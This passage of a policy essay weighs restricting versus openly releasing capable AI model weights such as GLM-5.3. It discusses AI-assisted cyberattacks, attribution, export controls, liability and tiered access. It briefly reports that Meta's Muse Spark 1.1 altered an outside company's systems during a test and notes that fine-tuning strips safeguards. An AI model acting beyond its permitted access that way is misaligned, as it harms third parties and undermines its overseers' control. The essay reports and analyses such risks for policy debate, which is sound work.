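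The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attack in which a suspected China-linked group took full control of 25 servers. Microsoft blamed another China-aligned group for a break-in at the software company ConnectWise. That group had used an openly available system of AI hacking agents against more than 2,250 organisations' accounts, in some cases gaining privileged access in under three hours.

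These incidents show that attackers were using AI, but not that the attacks depended on GLM-5.3. "AI-assisted" could describe an attack with any of dozens of models, and a system of agents can run on an open or closed model. The main public accounts up to early December did not trace any serious attack to GLM-5.3.

On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his earlier post but was "nervous about it". He admitted that he had not defined "fine", and that the word undersold the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He also gave some safety researchers more credit for describing a new era of instability in reasonable terms. But he still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and thought only the first had happened.

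He supported this with an experiment in which Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. An attacker would still have to get victims to the site and do something harmful with the files, so an attack may fail even after the attacker has found a flaw.

The predictions Lambert quotes from the other side are hard to score. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos in criminal or hostile hands would be "an actual disaster", which looks too strong so far. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe", but it gave no date or level of damage, so an uneventful month could not refute the claim.

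### What an absence of known attacks can show

How much the silence proves depends on how likely investigators were to notice an attack and connect it with the model. Suppose the release causes N extra serious attacks in its first weeks. A share d of them become public in that time, and investigators trace a share a of those to the model. If the attacks are independent and rare enough for the usual approximation, then:

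chance of no publicly traced attack = e^(−N × d × a)

Suppose d is 30% and a is 10%, values invented for illustration. With ten extra attacks, there would be a 74% chance that none was publicly traced to the model, so the silence Lambert observed would be normal. With 100, that chance would fall to 5%. The silence is therefore decent evidence against a very large number of extra attacks, but almost no evidence against a moderate number.

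Both shares could well be low for an open-weight model. Break-ins often become known only months later, and victims may have reasons not to report them. Anthropic could report that criminals had misused Claude because it could see what they were doing, but Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. Counting documented cases will therefore make closed models look more dangerous than open ones, even if attackers use open ones just as much.

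Attacks are also becoming harder to attribute to people. Jake Bernardes, the security chief of Gambit Security, says in *AI Lets One Attacker Look Like A Nation-State* (Hinton, 2026) that AI agents now let one unskilled attacker resemble a state. His company stands to gain from customers' fears, but the problem is real for investigators who use skill as a clue to who was responsible. If a cheap model supplies the skill, an attack that looks like a government's work may come from an amateur, and the model's help to amateurs will not appear in the statistics.

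The absence of reports is much stronger evidence when it comes to catastrophes. If an attack had shut down a country's power supply or banking system, everyone would have known within hours, whichever model the attackers had used. None of the October events was like that. This counts against predictions that a Mythos-level model would immediately cripple society, but it doesn't settle whether attacks will become faster and more frequent.

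A rise in attacks could be visible without tracing individual attacks, but the obvious figures mix several causes. Lambert points to an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities. Much of that rise could be good news, because a flaw that a defender reports can be fixed. The flaw becomes dangerous if attackers use it before people install the fix, or if the details leak first, as happened with PHP2Shell. The count also combines flaws found with closed models, with GLM-5.3 and without AI.

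Defenders also used GLM-5.3, which makes its effect on attackers harder to measure. If the model helped attackers cause 50 extra break-ins and helped defenders prevent 40, both sides would have gained a lot, but observers would see a net increase of only 10 and might conclude that attackers had gained little. The net figure is the right one for deciding whether to publish the model, but it could mislead people about the next model, because the balance can shift if that model is better at attack than at repair.

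### What the defenders' head start achieved

Lambert's claim that an open release of Mythos in April would never have caused a disaster is separate from his claim about GLM-5.3, and what happened in the autumn doesn't show whether it is true. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In those weeks, Glasswing's partners were finding flaws and other companies had time to prepare. The absence of a disaster after August is equally consistent with Lambert's view and with the view that this head start prevented one.

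Twenty weeks was a short delay, but a useful one under Commey's model of staged release. With the model's illustrative rates, defenders have a slightly better than even chance of deploying protection within 20 weeks and before adversaries find a substitute. With the two weeks that Z.ai allowed, the chance is about 9%.

Defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but the benefit depends on how many of them were repaired, how many users installed the repairs, and how many of them attackers would have discovered by August. Axios observed that researchers could already find many of the same bugs, so the total may overstate how much Glasswing added to defenders' abilities. But attackers could probably have found some of those bugs too, which made repairing them more useful.

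Events in October also showed that defenders had left many flaws unfixed during the head start. PHP and GitLab are well known, and a flaw from 2014 survived both Glasswing and Z.ai's own search. Defenders will probably never find every flaw within a few months, so a delay is useful mainly for removing the easiest and most damaging ones first.

Who gets early access also matters. Z.ai presented its release as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. This criticism has merit because volunteers maintain much of the software that large companies depend on. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that efforts to keep models out of the wrong hands may draw money and political attention away from upgrading vulnerable systems. But both are reasons to widen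 early access and pay for repairs. Z.ai could have given thousands of small teams hosted access to GLM-5.3 while withholding the weights for several more months.

### Commercial interests in the dispute

Almost everyone who supplied evidence about GLM-5.3 had a commercial interest. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, whose models cost much less, and it sells closed models, so it benefits from a finding that open rivals are dangerous. CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute also found GLM-5.3 unusually strong, which supports Anthropic's claim about the model's ability. Anthropic's comparison of safeguards deserves more caution, because Anthropic chose the techniques and its own models did best.

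Z.ai has reason to impress investors. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion and has since announced plans to list in Shanghai, according to CAISI. Good scores on hacking tests help advertise the company, as does the warning that its model was too capable to publish at once. The argument that small teams need affordable scanning also helps sell OpenVuln, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

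Nvidia built neither model but has a financial stake. It sells AI chips, and each organisation that hosts its own copy of an open-weight model is a possible customer. Restrictions on open models would shrink that market, so the company's support for openness is no more neutral than Anthropic's warnings. But Nvidia also sells chips to the developers of closed models, so it gains from AI's growth under either approach.

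CAISI's assessment is the most useful check on the companies' claims because CAISI has nothing to sell. But it is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its reports compare American models with Chinese ones while the two governments are competing over AI. The Japanese evaluation is valuable partly because it comes from neither country.

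## Whether restricted release follows from the objections

Suppose all four objections are right: risk ratchets up, nobody can recall published weights, tests of today's models are a poor guide to later ones, and fine-tuning removes safeguards. Developers and governments would then have good reason to distrust a low estimate of marginal risk. But it would not follow that they should withhold weights, because restricting release also has drawbacks and may not prevent the harm. For example, an American law against publishing GLM-5.3 would not have bound Z.ai, its Chinese developer.

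### Who controls the strongest models

If a few companies keep the only capable models, they decide who may use them and for what, and a government with authority over those companies can overrule them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, as Cody (2026) reports in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have suddenly lost access to it, while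 one running its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it.

Open weights don't make their users fully independent, however. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Sharma (2026) points out that a country can keep a downloaded model forever but still depends on the developer for the next one. The country also needs chips, cloud services and trained engineers. The system that Malaysia launched in 2025 and called sovereign AI was a DeepSeek model running on chips from Huawei, another Chinese company. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Some countries hedge against this dependence. Southeast Asia's main regional models, for example, deliberately build on both American and Chinese ones.

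The argument about power supports having good open models, but not necessarily publishing every model. A ceiling on the most dangerous abilities would at first preserve most of the benefit. But if the ceiling stays fixed while closed models improve, it will concentrate more power each year. Lyptus Research's figures imply that if a ceiling stopped open models from improving for a year, closed models could complete hacking tasks more than eight times as long as open models could, up from about twice as long now. Anyone who proposes a ceiling should therefore say who outside the leading companies will get access to the models above it.

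Safety researchers are one such group, since some of their work requires a model's weights. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the 2023 policy brief, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that open weights could advance research on risks, while closed models may make it easier to monitor how people use them. The essay also notes that little is known about how criminals and other attackers use AI. Companies that host models are in the best position to fill that gap, so open weights are not better for research in every respect.

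### Rules that weigh most on open developers

In a short version of their policy brief, published in *Science* in October 2024, Bommasani and colleagues warned that rules that never mention open models may still disproportionately harm their developers. The clearest example is liability for downstream harm, meaning harm that other people do with a model. A closed developer can reduce its liability by monitoring customers and closing accounts, but an open developer can't monitor or shut off downloaded copies.

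Rules on content provenance, which require developers to make AI-generated material identifiable, cause a similar problem. The developer of a closed model can add a watermark on its own servers, but someone running an open model may be able to turn the watermark off. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a post by the brief's authors, says that provenance requirements and downstream liability would amount to a de facto ban on open models.

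An unequal burden can be fair. In the earlier invented example, a closed model's safeguards stop 80 of 100 would-be attackers. If each developer has to pay for the attacks its model assists, the closed developer pays for 20 and the open developer for 100. Critics can fairly say that the open developer pays more because its model does more harm.

But suppose 90 of those 100 people would otherwise have used another open model. The new model then adds only 10 attacks, but its developer pays for all 100. Charging the developer only for marginal harm would correct this, but the developer would then owe nothing whenever an equivalent model already existed. The operators of the five asbestos mines could have made the same excuse. A court or legislature could instead divide the cost among all the developers whose models an attacker might have used, though it would struggle to work out the shares.

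Licensing, which requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, needs a rule for which models it covers. Governments have often based such rules on the amount of computing used in training. Bommasani and colleagues argued that these thresholds are a poor match for the best-documented harms of open models, such as abusive images. Image models small enough to run on a laptop can produce these images, and a threshold meant for the largest language models would miss them. This is a good objection to thresholds based on computing, but not to thresholds based on what a model can do in a particular dangerous field.

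### Defences beyond the model

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. These include export controls, licences and bans on open weights. They argue that such limits cannot stay effective, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. They recommend resilience instead, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

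Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in 2026 in another essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They write that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it. But governments can intervene against biological attacks at several later points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed model or a textbook. For software, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and more rewards for people who report flaws.

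Kapoor and Narayanan use the fuzzer as their historical example. Fuzzers have long been able to find flaws on a scale that people cannot match, and anyone can download one. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. When internet worms first spread, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

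Resilience measures such as DNA screening can stop attackers whom limits on model access miss. If those limits stop 80 of every 100 would-be attackers, and screening independently stops 80% of the remaining 20, then 4 get through instead of 20.

| Defences in place | Attackers who get through while the limits hold | Attackers who get through after an equivalent open release |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access only | 20 | 100 |
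| DNA screening only | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 4 | 20 |

Screening is more reliable than limiting access, and a government that relied only on access limits would be in serious trouble once they failed. But while the limits work, they reduce the number of successful attackers from 20 to 4. The example supports investing in resilience, but it doesn't show that restriction is useless.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that tests before release could give defenders more time. But they argue that if restriction gains only a few months, resilience is the urgent priority. That is reasonable, but those months are also more useful to a society that spends them building defences.

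Resilience is also hard to enforce, because someone has to fund the work, pass laws and persuade thousands of hospitals, software firms and laboratories to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well, and they think this weakness partly explains the appeal of restricting a few companies instead. They propose improving ordinary policymaking. Until that happens, critics can reasonably object to removing one defence before another is in place.

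In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting competition, including through open releases, but concede that this could make a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, harder to control. They therefore advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A government could only partly change course, because it can stop encouraging new open releases but cannot withdraw models already released.

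### What one country can enforce

American export rules have already faced this difficulty. In January 2025 the US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which *The Open Weight Paradox* describes as roughly double the computing used to train the most advanced models at the time. Companies could not have sent these weights to China or Russia. In other countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, only companies based in the most trusted countries could have stored them, and only in data centres with strict security.

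The rule exempted published weights. A company would have needed permission to store a powerful closed model abroad, but could have posted an equally powerful one online for anyone to download. The government never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

Controls on information have generally worked poorly. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, Sherman (2026) writes that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar comparison with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. Even with that physical bottleneck, enforcement has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency and decades of diplomacy.

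The advanced chip is AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the US government's Diffusion Rule and tightened controls on chips. Overseas data centres that use American technology now need a licence if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not affect weights already in circulation. The national security site Just Security similarly concludes that export controls in general may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

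Sharma reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration was considering trade restrictions on the company and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

The usual objection to a ban is that law-abiding companies would obey it while criminals downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, compares this with the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Many governments have banned guns despite this argument, and MacCarthy thinks public safety has greatly improved as a result. People usually get open models from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft,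 and an American ban can reach all of these companies.

This reply is right about casual misusers and about models too large to run at home. It is less convincing for determined groups, who can share copies by torrent, as people did with the first LLaMA model, and rent computers in another country. Models that people can run at home also keep improving. A ban could therefore reduce and delay misuse, but not prevent it.

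MacCarthy opposes banning all open models and wants to ban only those that fail a safety assessment. In August 2026 the US government's voluntary review programme apparently left out open-weight models. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, 1.2. MacCarthy saw no sense in exempting version 1.2 from rigorous testing just because its weights would be public. The case for including it in the programme is even stronger if reviewers test the modified versions that other people could make.

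The US constitution may also limit such bans. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour constraining dangerous AI, but they conclude that restricting open release would be a prior restraint, where officials block publication in advance. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, though Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights themselves. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Sharma also doubts that a true download ban would be lawful. Congress has so far restricted only the government's own purchase and use of Chinese models.

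### When others publish anyway

The lag figures suggest that one country would achieve little by restricting release alone. By Sebastian Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model trailed the best Chinese one by 84 days in December 2026. If only China had stopped its developers from publishing, the most capable open model would have been set back by at most 84 days. A restriction in the United States alone would not have set it back at all. If both countries had restricted release, the delay would have lasted until a developer in a third country caught up or somebody leaked a closed model.

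Critics of open release conclude that rivals' releases are a reason for an agreement between states, not for lower standards. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy to say that the United States cannot regulate AI at home because China will not. Governments also ban child sexual abuse material even though some people abroad will keep producing it. These replies show that a rival's conduct does not excuse a developer whose release would do additional harm, but they don't show that withholding a model helps when the rival's version is just as useful to the same people.

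Breaches of an agreement to hold back weights would be easier to detect than breaches of an agreement to limit training, since a country might train a model in secret. If a known company published a forbidden model, everyone would know the same day. Anonymous leaks would be harder to police, since a government could deny any involvement.

China's position on open-weight models is less settled than its recent releases suggest. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. Sharma adds that Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its own laboratories' most advanced models. An American policy that assumes China will always publish its weights could therefore be mistaken.

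Supporters of an agreement disagree about how to get one. MacCarthy would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, and argues that exempting open models removes a reason for China to cooperate. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks the United States needs strong open models of its own so that both countries would be making comparable commitments. Otherwise, China could see a proposed safety standard as an excuse to hold back Chinese industry.

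Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The payments could reward better safeguards and help developers who struggle to raise money because they give their weights away. But they would speed up the release of capable open models before any agreement existed, so the safety standard would need to be strict from the start.

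### Tiers of openness

Restricting only models above a threshold of dangerous ability would avoid most of the drawbacks of restriction, because most models are far below that threshold. *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 and reissued in February 2026, notes that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others, and warns against treating them all alike. It describes four tiers of treatment.

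| Treatment | Suitable models | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Most models | A risk assessment that meets current standards |
| Verified download | Advanced models above a safety threshold that have a clear scientific benefit | Checks on researchers' credentials, and secure storage to prevent leaks |
| Sandbox | Models that researchers can study without holding the weights | A controlled environment that someone pays for and maintains |
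| No release | Models that nobody can release safely | Withholding the model until better safeguards exist |

The verified downloads follow the example of biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to approved researchers. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most existing open models could stay available. Developers would plan to release models in stages, and a model could later move to a more open tier if safeguards improved.

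The tiers address the complaint that restriction shuts out safety researchers, but they do less for other people who need weights. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no academic credentials, and a hospital may want to run a model on its own patients' data. Both might qualify for a verified download if the rules covered trusted users generally, not only researchers. But each additional recipient increases the chance of a leak, so verified downloads suit models that would be harmful but not catastrophic if leaked.

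Under these tiers, Z.ai could have offered GLM-5.3 to small security teams through sandboxes and withheld the weights for longer. But the proposal depends on developers agreeing to this, and Z.ai had a commercial reason not to wait. *Beyond the Binary* also doesn't specify how capable a model must be before restriction should begin.

### Facts, values and the burden of proof

Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about facts, such as how long withholding weights delays people who would misuse them, how many attacks DNA screening and software repairs can stop, and whether a ban would deter anyone dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan think a delay of a few months is too short for restriction to achieve much, while AISI sees those months as time to prepare. Measuring how quickly defenders repair flaws after getting early access to a model would help settle who is right about hacking.

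Even with the same evidence, people would still disagree about how far a government should restrict harmless users to stop a few dangerous ones, and about whether to fear powerful companies more than powerful criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Critics can answer that someone who never agreed to a higher pandemic risk could reasonably reject that risk too. The principle protects developers from speculative restrictions, but it doesn't settle who should bear a risk that a release imposes on everyone else.

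While the facts remain uncertain, the burden of proof determines whether release is restricted. Kapoor and Narayanan think an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on publishing a new open model would always meet the first condition and usually the second. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a standard under which developers should release a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be managed, which puts the burden on them. The legal scholar Farahany summarises another argument, that the evidence does not yet support either side and governments should gather more before restricting anything. But letting releases continue in the meantime favours release, because it leaves the burden on those who want restriction.

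Supporters of restriction can also point out that developers cannot recall released weights, and opponents that governments may be slow to give up new powers. Kapoor and Narayanan note that bombings after the invention of dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance. But court rulings and government decisions eventually removed the American restrictions on encryption software. Governments can repeal a restriction, even one that has lasted far too long, while developers cannot undo a release.

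This difference justifies making the burden of proof depend on how dangerous a model could be. If the most dangerous version that others could realistically make of it is well below a published threshold, a government should have to justify restricting the model. Above the threshold, the developer should have to show that release is safe enough. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restriction to specify where they would draw the line, and a published threshold would do that. The threshold should probably be lower for biology than for hacking, because biological defences take longer to build and a single mistake could kill far more people.
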